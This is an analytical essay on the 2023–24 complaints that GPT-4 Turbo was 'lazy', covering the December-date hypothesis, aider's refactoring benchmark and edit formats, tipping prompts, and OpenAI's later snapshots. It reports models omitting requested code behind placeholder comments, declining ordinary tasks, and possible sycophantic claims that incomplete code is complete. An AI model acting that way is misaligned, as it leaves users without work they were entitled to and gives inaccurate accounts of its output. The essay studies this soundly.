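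Even if the system prompts did cause the gap, it need not have had anything to do with winter. Changing any word in a prompt can make the average answer slightly longer or shorter. If every month had its own small and meaningless effect on this one coding task, comparing any two months with 477 answers each would often produce a tiny p-value, and December's answers would be shorter than May's half the time.

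Lynch had a very large sample of answers, but he compared only two months and used only one task. More answers to the same two prompts would have measured the gap more precisely but would not have helped explain its cause. He needed to test the other ten months to see whether December stood out, and a few dozen different tasks to see whether it did so consistently. At about $14 a month, testing all twelve months with the same task would have cost roughly $170.

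### Later tests of dates in prompts

Researchers have since run tests much closer to this design, though on other models. Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Dating the Model*, put every date of 2024 into the system prompts of nine models and left everything else alone. The date did affect the scores. On HumanEval, the set of Python programming tasks, a model's best and worst dates differed by 4.8 percentage points on average. (The best and worst of a whole year will always look far apart, so this is not the effect of a typical change of date.)

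They then searched the multiple-choice scores for a pattern and didn't find one. Across 27 combinations of model and test, the typical correlation between how late in the year the date fell and how well the model scored was 0.02, effectively zero. But looking for a trend over the whole year is a poor way to find a dip confined to December. Even if a model's 31 worst days were exactly the days of December, the correlation would only be about −0.23. If December had hurt many models, however, their scores would have fallen together, and the researchers checked for that too. Two models were on the same side of their yearly averages on 51% of dates, about what chance would give.

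The same paper also suggests that dates are not special. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tried six ordinary wordings of the system prompt, such as "You are a helpful assistant", with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. Accuracy varied as much between the wordings as between the dates of 2024. They also tested an OpenAI model, GPT-5.1, every day from 3 to 9 December 2025, letting OpenAI's servers supply the real date. Its scores on one set of science questions differed by up to 4% within the week. A holiday habit can't explain differences between days so close together.

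None of this measures laziness directly. In the multiple-choice tests, the model answers with a single letter, so it can't give a shortened answer. *The Date You Didn't Set* (Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh, 2026) comes closer, because it measures the length of full written answers from six open models. It compares nine dates between 2024 and 2026, with randomness switched off so that the same prompt always gives the same answer. When the date changed, answer length changed by an average of 5% for Mistral's model, the steadiest, and 27% for SmolLM3, the least steady.

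Those figures are larger than Lynch's 5% but aren't directly comparable, because Zahran and colleagues measured the size of each change and ignored its direction. If one answer grew by 10% and another shrank by 10%, they would count as an average change of 10%. The average length may therefore have hardly changed. Scores followed this pattern. A change of date typically switched 6.6% of answers between right and wrong, but most of the switches cancelled out, so the overall score moved by only about two percentage points.

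One of Zahran and colleagues' results looks a little like a winter effect. For the two Llama models, the month mattered much more than the year. The researchers measured how far each date moved a model's token probabilities from those under a date in July. For the smaller Llama, January dates moved them five times as far as the typical date did, and December dates about twice as far. But these shifts don't show whether answers got shorter or worse. The researchers scored accuracy on only about 15 dates from those three years for each model and test, and none of these dates lowered any model's accuracy by a statistically significant amount. January is also the month furthest from July, and Llama's system prompt gives December 2023 as its knowledge cut-off, right above the current date. The researchers could not tell which of these was responsible. For Mistral's model, the year mattered and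 the month hardly did, and for SmolLM3 neither stood out.

A cruder experiment addresses whether a model responds to the meaning of a date or only to its characters. In *Profanity Patterns*, a post for the security company SplxAI, Schultz (2024) asked GPT-3.5 Turbo to type a swear word eight times, and repeated the request 100 times for each day of three years. The share of requests the model declined rose and fell over the year. Schultz then ran the test with the date in digits and again with the date in words, and got very different curves, which should not happen if the model is responding to the time of year. When he had the model play a salesman who chooses a discount, however, the two formats gave similar curves, so the meaning of a date may sometimes matter. The main test also measured refusals to swear, which are very different from leaving functions out of code.

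A few studies have looked at the time of day or week rather than the time of year. *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance* (2026), for example, tracked GPT-4o by hour and weekday. As for the December date, the later evidence makes it easy to believe that Lynch's two system prompts produced answers of different average length, but gives little reason to think the month caused the difference.

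### What a 5% difference would explain

Even if Lynch was right that a December date shortened GPT-4 Turbo's answers by 5%, length is a poor measure of work done. An answer can be 212 characters shorter because the model wrote fewer comments or a shorter closing explanation, and the program may be just as complete. Lynch could have counted placeholders or run the programs, and either would have measured laziness better than counting characters. Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?* reported the 5% figure and rightly called the hypothesis "not proven", while TechRadar treated it as a 5% drop in productivity.

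The size of the difference doesn't match the complaints either. Users described a 15-row table cut to one row, or a file in which a comment had replaced most of the functions. Making every answer 5% shorter would not produce omissions like these, and few people would notice the change.

The average could also have fallen because a few answers became much shorter. If nine December answers in ten were as long as in May and the tenth was half as long, the average would also fall by 5%, and programmers would certainly notice the tenth. Lynch's two averages are compatible with either pattern. This possibility is the best reason to take his result seriously as an explanation of the complaints, but it also exposes a weakness in Arawjo's follow-up. The usual test for data that don't follow a bell curve, the Mann-Whitney test, ranks the answers by length and is little affected by how short the shortest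 ones are. If Arawjo used it, then even with 240 answers a month it would have detected this pattern slightly less than half the time. A chart of the lengths or a count of the very short answers would be a better way to look for it.

The timing of the complaints is a bigger problem for the hypothesis. GPT-4 refused to list the weeks for Wensing on 27 November, and Mollick, Krishnan and Hartford all complained on the 28th, when the system prompt still gave a November date. Lynch didn't test November. If the winter break is extended to include Thanksgiving, which fell on 23 November that year, the hypothesis starts to fit any date on which people complained. It doesn't explain why a user asked in June whether GPT-4 was becoming lazy. It also implies that the problem should have gone away by itself in January, but OpenAI still saw a need for a new model late that month.

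Developers who called GPT-4 Turbo through the API had to write a date into the prompt themselves, as Lynch did. If the model also left placeholders in code when the prompt contained no date, something other than December caused them.

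## Measuring omitted code, and the prompts that were meant to prevent it

GPT-4 Turbo also left placeholders in code it wrote outside ChatGPT. Paul Gauthier develops aider, an open-source tool that sends a user's files and request to a language model through the API and saves the model's changes to disk. Aider supplies its own system prompt, so ChatGPT's prompt could not have shortened the answers Gauthier saw. Nothing in his account suggests that aider's prompt contained a date.

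In an early test in November 2023, he gave the new model, gpt-4-1106-preview, 133 short Python exercises from the teaching site Exercism. It did significantly better on the first try than the March and June versions of GPT-4. Aider's *GPT code editing benchmarks* explains that the model fills in an unfinished program for each exercise, and aider runs tests on the result. If any fail, the model gets the error messages and a second try.

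Most of the exercises need only a few dozen lines of code. According to Aider's *Unified diffs make GPT-4 Turbo 3X less lazy*, which Gauthier published in December, GPT-4 Turbo was typically lazy on two or three of them, the ones that had the most code and involved refactoring (reorganising a program without changing what it does). Failing three of the 133 exercises would lower a score by just over two percentage points, so a model could score higher on this benchmark while doing worse on the long tasks people were complaining about.

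### Tasks that provoke omission

Gauthier built a new benchmark from long code. His script searched nine popular open-source Python projects for fairly long methods (functions that belong to a class, which is a bundle of related code and data). The class had to contain at least twice as much code as the method. The method also could not use `self`, the variable through which a method reaches the rest of its class, so that moving it out of the class would be simple. The script found 89 suitable files, and each became a task.

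One task concerns `CsrfViewMiddleware`, a class in the web framework Django that protects sites against forged requests. The instruction is to turn its method `_set_csrf_cookie` into a standalone function with the same name, and to update any calls to it. A correct answer copies the body of the method to the top level of the file, deletes the method from the class and removes `self.` from the calls. A lazy answer might contain this:

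```python
def _set_csrf_cookie(request, response):
    # ... include original method body ...
```

Gauthier's test detects such omissions by counting nodes in the parsed code. Python's parser turns a program into an abstract syntax tree, whose nodes are elements such as function definitions, calls and variable names. An ordinary line of Python has roughly ten nodes, and the methods in the benchmark had from 100 to more than 250. The parser discards comments, so a placeholder comment of any length adds no nodes.

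The test makes four checks. The new file must be valid Python, the function must exist at the top level, and it must have about as many nodes as the original method. The class must still exist, smaller by about the number of nodes in the method. The lazy answer above fails the first check because Python does not allow a function that contains only a comment. Adding the do-nothing statement `pass` would make it valid, but the function would then have five nodes, while the original had at least 100. If the model moved the method correctly but replaced the rest of the class with a comment, the class would shrink too much.

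This test suits the question of underreach well because the task is close to cut and paste, so difficulty is unlikely to explain a missing method body. But Gauthier called it a basic sanity check, and it can pass a broken program. None of the four checks covers the calls. For example, if the model failed to update one, the program would crash when it reached that line, but the node counts would barely change.

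### From search/replace blocks to unified diffs

A model can do the refactoring correctly and still fail if aider can't apply its changes to the file. Aider therefore specifies an edit format, the layout in which the model must write those changes. For GPT-4, aider had been using search/replace blocks, in which the model copies the lines to be changed and then writes their replacements.

In December, Gauthier switched GPT-4 Turbo to unified diffs, the format that the version-control program git uses by default to show changes. This diff corrects the date format in a function that reads invoices:

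```diff
@@ ... @@
-def parse_invoice(line):
-    day = datetime.strptime(line[:10], "%m/%d/%Y")
-    return day, line[11:]
+def parse_invoice(line):
+    day = datetime.strptime(line[:10], "%d/%m/%Y")
+    return day, line[11:]
```

A minus sign marks a line to remove, a plus sign marks a line to add, and a leading space marks a line to keep. The top line of a normal diff also gives line numbers, but GPT-4 was so bad at these that aider told it to leave them out. Aider instead searches the file for the old lines and replaces them with the new ones. The two formats therefore contain the same information.

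Switching from search/replace blocks to unified diffs raised gpt-4-1106-preview's pass rate on the 89 tasks from 20% to 61% and reduced the number of tasks with lazy comments from 12 to four. Gauthier had also tried using line numbers, telling the model to be tireless and diligent, and having it return edits as structured data through OpenAI's function-calling feature. Unified diffs worked much better than any of these.

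Gauthier's explanation was that a model writing a diff behaves more as if it were producing data for a program than talking to a person. The programs that usually read diffs can't act on an informal remark such as "add logic here". This is plausible for a system that predicts text, because tutorials and forum answers often leave out code the reader already has, while diffs usually come from software that copies every changed line. Asking for a diff may make a placeholder less likely. But a search/replace block is also meant for a program, so the intended reader can't be the whole explanation. GPT-4 may have seen many more diffs than search/replace blocks in training.

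### How much less lazy?

The "3X" in Gauthier's title comes from the fall from 12 tasks to four. These counts are so small that, if the two runs are treated as independent samples, a 95% confidence interval for the reduction ranges from almost none to about ninefold.

Both runs used the same 89 tasks, so it also matters which four had lazy comments with unified diffs. If all four were among the original 12, then eight tasks improved and none got worse, a split that lopsided would happen by chance about once in 128 tries. If all four were new, then 12 tasks improved and four got worse, which is much less convincing because it would happen by chance about once in 13 tries. Aider's article does not identify the four tasks. Unified diffs probably did reduce lazy comments, but the true reduction could easily be twofold or fivefold.

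The rise in the score is far too large to be due to chance, but fewer lazy comments can explain only a small part of it. The model passed about 18 tasks with search/replace blocks and about 54 with unified diffs, a gain of 36. Only eight fewer tasks had lazy comments, so even if all eight became passes, the other 28 must have come from something else. With search/replace blocks, the model failed about 71 tasks, and at least 59 of those had no lazy comment.

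Some of the 59 may still have been omissions. Gauthier's measures of laziness included new comments containing "...", and counting those would miss placeholders worded differently and code that the model left out without a comment. Others were probably edits that aider couldn't apply. GPT-4 often made small mistakes when copying old code, such as dropping a comment or a blank line, so the lines it tried to replace didn't match anything in the file.

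Aider's system prompt also encouraged GPT-4 to rewrite whole functions, as in the invoice example, instead of changing scattered single lines. Without that advice, editing errors rose by 30–50%. Gauthier also wrote software that tried to repair faulty diffs, for example by correcting the indentation or breaking a large edit into smaller ones. When he turned these repairs off, editing errors on the Exercism exercises went up ninefold. The 61% therefore reflects the instructions and repairs as well as the diff notation. It shows that aider got much better at obtaining usable edits from GPT-4 Turbo, which is a broader improvement than making the model less lazy.

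### The June GPT-4 on the same tasks

Gauthier gave the same tasks to gpt-4-0613, the June snapshot of GPT-4. Its results look much like GPT-4 Turbo's:

| Model | Search/replace blocks | Unified diffs | Highest possible score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | 20% | 61% | 100% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 26% | 59% | 72% |

The scores are not directly comparable, because 28% of the files were too large for the June model's context window of about 8,000 tokens, and it failed those tasks automatically. On the files that fit, it scored about 36% and 82%. But comparing the 82% with GPT-4 Turbo's 61% would unfairly favor the June model, because GPT-4 Turbo's score includes the largest files, which were probably the hardest.

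The published figures allow a partial comparison on the roughly 64 files small enough for the June model to read. With search/replace blocks, the June model passed about 23 of them, while GPT-4 Turbo passed only about 18 tasks of any size. The June model therefore did better on these files, though a difference of about five could be luck. With unified diffs, the June model passed about 53 of the 64. GPT-4 Turbo passed between 29 and 54 of them, depending on how many of its 54 passes were on large files, so it was either about as good as the June model on these files or considerably worse.

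Together with the November exercises, this loosely fits what users were saying. GPT-4 Turbo beat the older model on short programs and had no clear advantage on long ones that both could handle. But Aider's results don't include a count of lazy comments for the June model, so the benchmark can't show that GPT-4 Turbo left out more code than GPT-4 had.

With unified diffs, the June model's score rose by 33 percentage points, against 41 for GPT-4 Turbo, even though it could not exceed 72%. The June model should have gained much less if diffs had worked mainly by fixing a fault peculiar to GPT-4 Turbo. Gauthier used the same benchmark again in January 2024, and the forum thread *New Benchmark shows the new gpt-4-0125-preview is lazier than the previous version* reported his findings.

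### Edit formats on later models

Later tests confirm that the edit format can hide what a model is able to do. The programmer _can1357 (2026), in *I Improved 15 LLMs at Coding in One Afternoon*, planted small bugs in files from React, a JavaScript library, and had 16 models fix them using three different edit tools. There were 180 tasks, and each model attempted them three times with each tool. One model, Grok Code Fast 1, succeeded on 6.7% of tasks with a format similar to a diff. It reached 68.3% with a format that labels every line with a short code, so that the model can cite the label and need not copy the line. The model had known how to fix most of the bugs, but its patches kept failing. (The same post credits GPT-4 Turbo with the rise from 26% to 59%, which was the June GPT-4's.)

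In that test, the diff-like format was the worst for nearly every model. *Diff-XYZ* (Glukhov, Bogomolov and colleagues, 2025), a study from the software company JetBrains, also found that unified diffs had lost their advantage. Each model received the old and new versions of the code for 1,000 real changes in five programming languages and had to write the difference. The model did not have to work out the change itself, so the scores mostly reflect how well it handled the notation. The table gives the share of changes that the larger commercial models reproduced exactly.

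| Model | Unified diff | Unified diff without line numbers | Search/replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 41% | 30% | 73% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81% | 69% | 95% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 82% | 83% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72% | 76% | 88% |

The middle column is the kind of diff that aider used, and for GPT-4o it was less than half as reliable as search/replace. This makes it unlikely that unified diffs are better for language models in general, but it doesn't refute Gauthier's result. Glukhov and colleagues tested other models and didn't count placeholders. Their software also rejected a whole diff if any part of it failed to apply, whereas aider's tried to repair it. Gauthier didn't treat unified diffs as better for every model either. When Claude 3 Opus came out in 2024, he found that it worked best in aider with search/replace blocks.

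In 2023 Gauthier dropped line numbers from his diff format and asked the model for whole functions, and these two rules have held up better than the format itself. Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *To Diff or Not to Diff?*, trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, to edit code in several formats and averaged its scores over five sets of tasks. The model scored 57% when it rewrote the entire program, but only 14% to 38% with diffs that depended on line numbers. It scored up to 54% with diffs that located the change by the surrounding text, and 57% with those that replaced whole functions.

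Diffs don't always save text, either. *Cascaded Code Editing* (2026) found that unified diffs used more tokens than rewriting the whole file, because the model had to copy so much old code to show where each change belonged. Compared with search/replace blocks, unified diffs scored slightly lower and used about 8% more tokens in one set of tests and 12% more in another.

### Tips, missing fingers and trauma

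People using the ChatGPT website had no tool to apply diffs, so most could change only the wording of their requests. They offered ChatGPT money, told it that they had no fingers and couldn't type the missing code, or said that incomplete code would traumatise them.

The tip began as a joke. Theia Vogel, a programmer, had posted about ChatGPT asking for a tip after checking some code, and another user wondered whether tipping would improve its work. Vogel tried it and posted the results on 1 December 2023. According to Mauran's *ChatGPT gives longer responses if you 'tip it $200'*, Vogel asked for code written with PyTorch, a machine-learning library, and added one of three endings to the request. Vogel averaged the length of five answers for each version. Answers were 11% longer than the baseline when Vogel offered $200 for a perfect solution, 6% longer when the offer was $20, and 2% shorter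 when Vogel said there would be no tip.

Vogel's test is only suggestive, because five answers for each ending are very few. In Rob Lynch's test of the December date, the length of individual GPT-4 Turbo answers had a standard deviation of about 15% of the average. If Vogel's answers varied as much, the gap between two averages of five would have a standard error of about 9.5%, and chance alone would produce a gap of 11% or more about a quarter of the time. Detecting a true effect of that size reliably would take around 30 answers for each ending. The four averages did come out in the expected order, from no tip to the largest, which would happen by chance only once in 24 tries.

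Vogel had reason to expect tips to have some effect. People on some internet forums, such as those about bitcoin, tip for good answers, so a model trained on raw text from the internet might link tips with longer answers. Vogel told Mauran that post-training should have removed the link and that the size of the effect was a surprise.

News coverage claimed more than the numbers could support. The Windows Central headline *ChatGPT will provide more detailed and accurate responses* claimed greater accuracy, but Vogel had measured only length. Mauran asked ChatGPT for the best films of 2023 and got two top-ten lists when offering a tip and one when not. Mauran had not asked for two lists, and the shorter answer left out nothing in the request.

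Gauthier tested the appeals on his refactoring tasks, where the result depended on complete code. He added a prompt saying that the user was blind, had no hands, would tip $2,000 and feared the trauma of truncated code. He reported that this prompt lowered scores for both search/replace blocks and unified diffs. Because he put all the appeals in one prompt, his test can't show which of them lowered the scores, or whether one would have helped on its own. It is still better evidence than Vogel's about the complaint itself, since it used 89 tasks and checked the code.

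Both results could be right. Vogel asked for new code in a chat, where extra length might come from more comments or a longer explanation. Gauthier asked for changes to existing files, where length can do harm because the model has to copy old lines accurately. If it copies each line correctly 99% of the time, it has about an 82% chance of copying 20 lines without a mistake, but only a 67% chance for 40 lines. Aider's repairs would catch many of these mistakes, but a longer edit would still give the model more chances to make one.

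Gauthier's own theory suggests another reason. If diffs help because the model writes as though a program will read the result, telling it that the user is blind and has no hands should have the opposite effect. It makes the exchange a conversation with a person again, and placeholders are common in conversational answers.

The remedies could also have seemed to work even if they did nothing. People usually tried them after getting a lazy answer. If ChatGPT cut short one long answer in five, a second attempt would be complete four times in five, whatever the user added to the prompt. A user who added an offer of $200 would probably credit the offer for the complete answer.

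Later research on emotional prompts has found mostly small effects. In *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested three open models on questions from six benchmarks, adding a sentence before each question that expressed happiness, sadness, fear, anger, disgust or surprise. The added sentence usually changed accuracy little. Accuracy varied more on questions about social situations, where a person's feelings might plausibly matter to the answer. On a set of medical questions, changing "I am afraid" to "I am extremely afraid" made only a modest further difference, and sentences written by graduate students gave the same general result as those written by GPT-4o.

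The effect of an emotion also depended on the question. Zhao and colleagues trained a small program to choose one of the six emotions for each question, and this gave more reliable gains than using the same emotion every time. A plea that helped with one request could therefore be useless for the next, which would make advice shared on social media hard to rely on.

Patel and Liang (2026), in *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity*, were more positive about such prompts. They compared prompts expressing joy, encouragement, anger and insecurity at different strengths, and found that the positive emotions led to more accurate and less toxic answers. The same prompts also made the models more sycophantic, or inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear. That could hurt users who need a complete file, because a sycophantic model might call its code complete when it isn't. Neither study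 asked for long programs or counted missing code, so Gauthier's 89 tasks remain the more direct test of whether pleading with GPT-4 Turbo made it write complete code.

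## The January 2024 update and whether it fixed the problem

Prompts and edit formats could only work around GPT-4 Turbo's tendency to leave work out. On 25 January 2024, seven weeks after acknowledging the complaints, OpenAI released a new snapshot, gpt-4-0125-preview. It announced the snapshot in a few lines of *New embedding models and API updates* (2024), a post mostly about other products. The company wrote that the snapshot handled tasks such as code generation "more thoroughly" than the November one and was "intended to reduce" laziness.

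OpenAI did not explain what had caused the laziness or how it had tried to fix it, and it published no measurements of the improvement. It did publish test scores for its new embedding models, which turn text into numbers so that software can compare meanings. The smaller one raised the average score on a multilingual search test from 31.4% to 44.0%. Without a similar figure for unfinished tasks, developers could not tell how much improvement to expect. Mah (2024) remarked that OpenAI had given the fix little prominence in its announcement, but the article's title, *OpenAI’s GPT-4 Turbo Update Fixes Laziness Problem*, was a stronger claim than OpenAI had made.

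The post reported one bug fix for GPT-4 Turbo, but it was for a fault in non-English text. In November, two OpenAI employees had blamed a known software bug for at least some of the laziness. Owen Campbell-Moore, who had called it a bug, is among those credited at the end of the January post. If engineers had fixed such a bug, the post was the obvious place to announce it. OpenAI offered a new model instead, which suggests it thought at least part of the problem was in the model, although it could also have fixed a server fault without announcing it.

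The two snapshots differed in their training data as well as in how often they left work out. According to OpenAI's table of models, which awacke1 copied into the forum post *GPT 4 0125 Preview Results*, the new snapshot's training data ended in December 2023 and the November snapshot's in April 2023. A developer who got fuller answers in January therefore could not trace them to a particular fix.

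The release was for developers using the API. Those whose programs called gpt-4-1106-preview stayed on the November snapshot until they changed the name. OpenAI also introduced a second name, gpt-4-turbo-preview, which would always point to the latest version. OpenAI did not announce whether or when ChatGPT would get the new model.

### Altman's post and ChatGPT

On 4 February, ten days after the release, Sam Altman posted on X that GPT-4 had got off to a slow start with its new year's resolutions but should now be "much less lazy". Tom's Guide, in *ChatGPT will be ‘much less lazy’ in future*, took the slow start to mean that OpenAI's updates had not worked immediately. That may be right, but Altman may only have been joking about the new year.

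Altman did not name a snapshot or describe a change. Nagpaul wrote that the post came with news of a software update, and OpenAI did not respond to a request for comment. The simplest explanation is that ChatGPT had by then received the January snapshot or something close to it. But Altman's post is also consistent with OpenAI having rewritten ChatGPT's system prompt or changed how its servers ran the model, so it is not publicly established what changed in ChatGPT by 4 February.

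Outside tests of the January snapshot can't show whether Altman was right, because a better prompt might have improved ChatGPT even if the snapshot was as lazy as its predecessor.

### The January snapshot outside OpenAI

As soon as the January snapshot came out, Paul Gauthier reran aider's refactoring tasks, which check whether a model can move a long method without losing any of its code. He concluded that the new snapshot was lazier than November's. A user reported this to the makers of Cursor, an AI code editor, in *New Benchmark shows the new gpt-4-0125-preview is lazier than the previous version*. The user had considered buying Cursor licences for a whole team but decided against it because the team would have had to use the Turbo models.

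In Gauthier's tests, whether the January snapshot beat the November one depended on the edit format. When the models wrote their changes as unified diffs, the January snapshot scored lower than the November one, which had passed 61% of the 89 tasks. With search/replace blocks, the January snapshot scored higher than the November one's 20%, but still lower than either snapshot scored with diffs. The diff result mattered more to aider's users because aider used diffs for GPT-4 Turbo by default.

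Aider's *Release history* says that version 0.23.0 let users select the new snapshot, gpt-4-0125-preview, but the shortcut for GPT-4 Turbo still selected the November snapshot.

The January snapshot did well on short programs. According to Aider's March report, it solved 54.1% of aider's 133 ordinary Python exercises (about 72) on the first try, about the same as Anthropic's then-new Claude 3 Opus. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 had solved 51% (about 68). But exercises this short leave little room for the omissions users were complaining about.

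Staff at Cursor liked the update more than Gauthier did. They called the January snapshot much better than November's, though still pretty lazy at times. They had not yet decided whether to remove GPT-4 Turbo from one of Cursor's editing commands because of the laziness.

One Cursor user's experience shows how much the prompt could matter. The user had tried to refactor a Python file and given up. Three days later, the editor produced about 400 lines for the same file, spread over four answers, without any arguing. When the user asked what had changed, Cursor's staff replied that they had gone back to a prompt written before the January snapshot came out. They were still using the January snapshot itself. The improvement could have been luck, since it was one file and answers vary, but the staff evidently thought the prompt still needed to counter the laziness. (Splitting the code over four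 answers need not have been underreach. At ten tokens a line, 400 lines come to about 4,000 tokens, close to the limit for a single answer even before any explanation.)

Other users saw no improvement. Two days after the release, someone who had tried the new snapshot wrote in *Re-evaluate GPT-4 ! Add a ELO-graph over time to the leaderboard* that it seemed as incapable as the previous one, but was unsure whether it was any less lazy. The November snapshot had kept writing comments such as "fill all code here" even after repeated instructions not to, so a few tests over two days were unlikely to settle whether the new one did so less often.

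### The April snapshot

OpenAI released another version in April 2024, GPT-4 Turbo with Vision, which also accepted images. It passed only 34% of the refactoring tasks, and Gauthier called it the laziest of the GPT-4 Turbo models, according to Best of AI's *GPT-4 Turbo with Vision is a step backwards for coding*, a summary of his results. It often wrote comments in place of necessary code. It also scored 62% on the ordinary exercises, lower than any earlier GPT-4 model, and the November snapshot remained aider's default.

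On the 89 refactoring tasks, a score of 34% is about 30 passes, while the November snapshot passed about 54 with unified diffs. That gap of 24 tasks is too large to be chance. With a single run of each model and scores in this range, chance becomes an unlikely explanation once the difference reaches about 14 percentage points, or 12 or 13 tasks.

This comparison also depends on the edit format. The April snapshot's 34% is far below the November snapshot's score with unified diffs but well above the 20% that the November snapshot scored with search/replace blocks. April is therefore a step backwards only compared with November's result using diffs. That is the fairer comparison for aider's users, who would have been getting diffs from the November snapshot, but someone using a tool built on search/replace blocks had no reason to expect the same ranking.

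GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, did much better. Best of AI's *GPT-4o takes #1 & #2 on the Aider LLM leaderboards* (2024) reports that it passed 62.9% of the refactoring tasks, second to Claude 3 Opus at 72.3%. GPT-4o's score roughly matched the November snapshot's best, so on this measure, at least, the January update did not start a steady improvement.

### How the reports can all be accurate

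OpenAI and staff at Cursor found the January snapshot better, while Gauthier found it worse. They could all be right because they used different prompts, asked for different kinds of work, and measured success differently.

Aider's instructions suited the November snapshot. Gauthier had developed the diff format with that model in December, and aider's release notes list further improvements to the format in versions 0.21.0 and 0.22.0. The next version added support for the January snapshot, which therefore had to follow instructions that Gauthier had refined by watching the November model's mistakes. It might have scored higher with instructions refined for its own mistakes.

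Prompts alone can make that kind of difference. In late 2023, before aider adopted diffs, better prompts raised the June GPT-4's score on the ordinary exercises from 47% to 51% on the first try, and from 64% to 71% when it was allowed a second. That seven-point gain is as large as many of the differences between successive models that people cited in arguments about laziness.

In its promise, OpenAI mentioned code generation, which suggests writing new programs, whereas aider's benchmark tests how well a model edits existing ones. A model could write more complete programs and still be worse at copying the old lines that an edit has to match.

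Such a change would lower the refactoring score. With unified diffs, the November snapshot failed about 35 of the 89 tasks but wrote lazy comments on only four. If the January snapshot had never written a lazy comment and had passed all four of those tasks as a result, it would have scored about 65%, up from the November snapshot's 61%. But if it had also copied old lines less accurately and so failed ten tasks that the November snapshot had passed, it would have scored about 54% on the "laziness" benchmark, lower than the November snapshot despite being less lazy.

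That example doesn't show that Gauthier was mistaken. Some of the failures without lazy comments may have been silent omissions, which are at least as bad for the user. But a count of lazy comments for each snapshot would test OpenAI's claim better than the overall score does. The claim that the April snapshot was lazy is better supported, because its low score comes with a description of code replaced by comments.

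The forum thread *GPT-4-Turbo models perform better the older GPT-4 models in LMSys benchmark* pointed to a public leaderboard on which the Turbo models were well ahead of older versions of GPT-4, including on coding questions. LMSYS, a research group, based the leaderboard on votes from people who compared two unlabelled answers and chose the one they preferred. The votes are good evidence that people liked the Turbo models' answers. But someone who reads two programs without running them may not notice or mind that a function is missing, so a model can win most of these votes and still often fail to return a complete file.

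The update probably reduced laziness for Cursor and its users, but it did not bring better results for aider's users. None of this evidence shows how often either snapshot left out requested work in ordinary use. OpenAI would have needed to publish that figure to show that it had kept its promise.

### Completeness and brevity in OpenAI's guidance

In May 2024, four months after the January update, OpenAI published the first version of its Model Spec. The company already wanted its models to produce usable results rather than partial ones, with as little redundant text as possible, and to take on laborious tasks without complaint.

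These aims conflict because the same text can be redundant for one user and essential for another. A programmer who will correct one line of a 400-line file by hand doesn't need the other 399. At ten tokens a line and GPT-4 Turbo's price of three cents per thousand output tokens, the whole file costs about 12 cents, while the corrected line and a few lines around it cost well under one. But a tool that overwrites the old file with the answer needs all 400 lines.

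Aider's release history shows that its developer had to prompt models for both completeness and brevity. Before GPT-4 Turbo existed, version 0.11.0 strengthened the prompt that told GPT-3.5 not to skip code. Version 0.17.0, which added support for the November models, asked for more concise search/replace blocks. The requests are compatible because a block can include fewer unchanged lines without leaving out any new ones. The model has to distinguish the lines aider can find for itself from those the answer must include.

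In the Model Spec, OpenAI settles most of the conflict by having models generally do what the user asks without questioning it, even if the answer has to be long. Preferences also carry over between messages, so if a user asks for full code files instead of snippets, later answers should contain full files too. This would have covered Nick Dobos's complaint, since he told ChatGPT to leave out placeholders and got more of them.

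When the user has expressed no preference, the guidance favors keeping repeated material short. If a model has already supplied a program and its first fix causes another error, OpenAI wants the second answer to describe only the new change. This is sensible, but it means that a short answer can be right at one point in a conversation and incomplete at another. A model that learned to give only the changes, but not when to do so, would produce the kind of fragments that people complained about.

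The 2025 version is more precise. For a minor change to a long piece of code, the model should normally return the changed part with enough surrounding code for the user to locate it. For a medium-length essay that needs small changes in every paragraph, it should return the whole essay. The spread of the changes therefore matters as much as their size. By this standard, a comment may be acceptable in place of unchanged code, but a comment such as "include original method body" is not acceptable in Gauthier's tasks, because the model was supposed to move that method and its body was the main thing the answer had to contain.

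The Model Spec describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, but it is not evidence that they do. In April 2025, nearly a year after the first Model Spec, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 with a guide for developers, OpenAI's *GPT-4.1*. The company said the model followed instructions more closely and literally than its predecessors, and that if it misbehaved, one firm and clear sentence was almost always enough to correct it. But OpenAI also warned that, in isolated cases, GPT-4.1 resisted producing very long, repetitive outputs, such as an analysis of hundreds of items one by one. The output limit does not explain this, since GPT-4.1 could write up to 32,768 tokens in one answer, eight times GPT-4 Turbo's limit.

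OpenAI's advice was to tell the model strongly to write everything out, and to consider dividing the job or accepting a more concise result. Dividing the job helps even if the model is just as likely to stop early after each item in a small batch. Suppose that chance is 0.5%. The model would finish all 300 items in one answer only about 22% of the time, but in batches of 20, about 90% of answers would be complete. The chance that all 15 batches succeed the first time is still 22%, but a program can count the items in each answer and repeat only the incomplete batches, usually one or two of them.

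## Training as an explanation: why models stop short on long tasks

OpenAI responded to the complaints by releasing a new model, and had earlier written that two training runs on the same data can produce noticeably different chatbots. Both facts suggest that GPT-4 Turbo's laziness came at least partly from its training. Outsiders can't trace the behavior to a particular training step because OpenAI hasn't published the details, but they can work out that a small change in the model would have been enough to cause the complaints.

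Suppose a user asks for a file of 40 functions, and the model has a 2% chance of skipping each one. It will complete the whole file 45% of the time (0.98⁴⁰). If the chance of skipping rises to 5%, it will complete the file only 13% of the time. On a file of three functions, the same change lowers the completion rate from 94% to 86%, which few users would notice. The last column of the table gives an estimate of how many answers a tester would need from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the change.

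| Functions requested | Complete answers if the model skips 2% | Complete answers if the model skips 5% | Answers needed from each model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 95% | about 590 |
| 3 | 94% | 86% | about 200 |
| 10 | 82% | 60% | about 70 |
| 40 | 45% | 13% | about 30 |

If OpenAI tested mostly short requests, it could have missed this change, because the score on one-function exercises would fall by only three percentage points.

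The calculation treats each function as a separate risk, but a comment such as "implement the remaining functions in the same way" replaces every function after it. The chance of a complete file stays the same, but incomplete files are missing much more. If the first omission ends the code, a file meant to have 40 functions is missing 13 on average at the 2% rate and 23 at the 5% rate, compared with about one and two if omissions are separate. The larger losses are closer to what users described, which was a few finished functions and then a comment.

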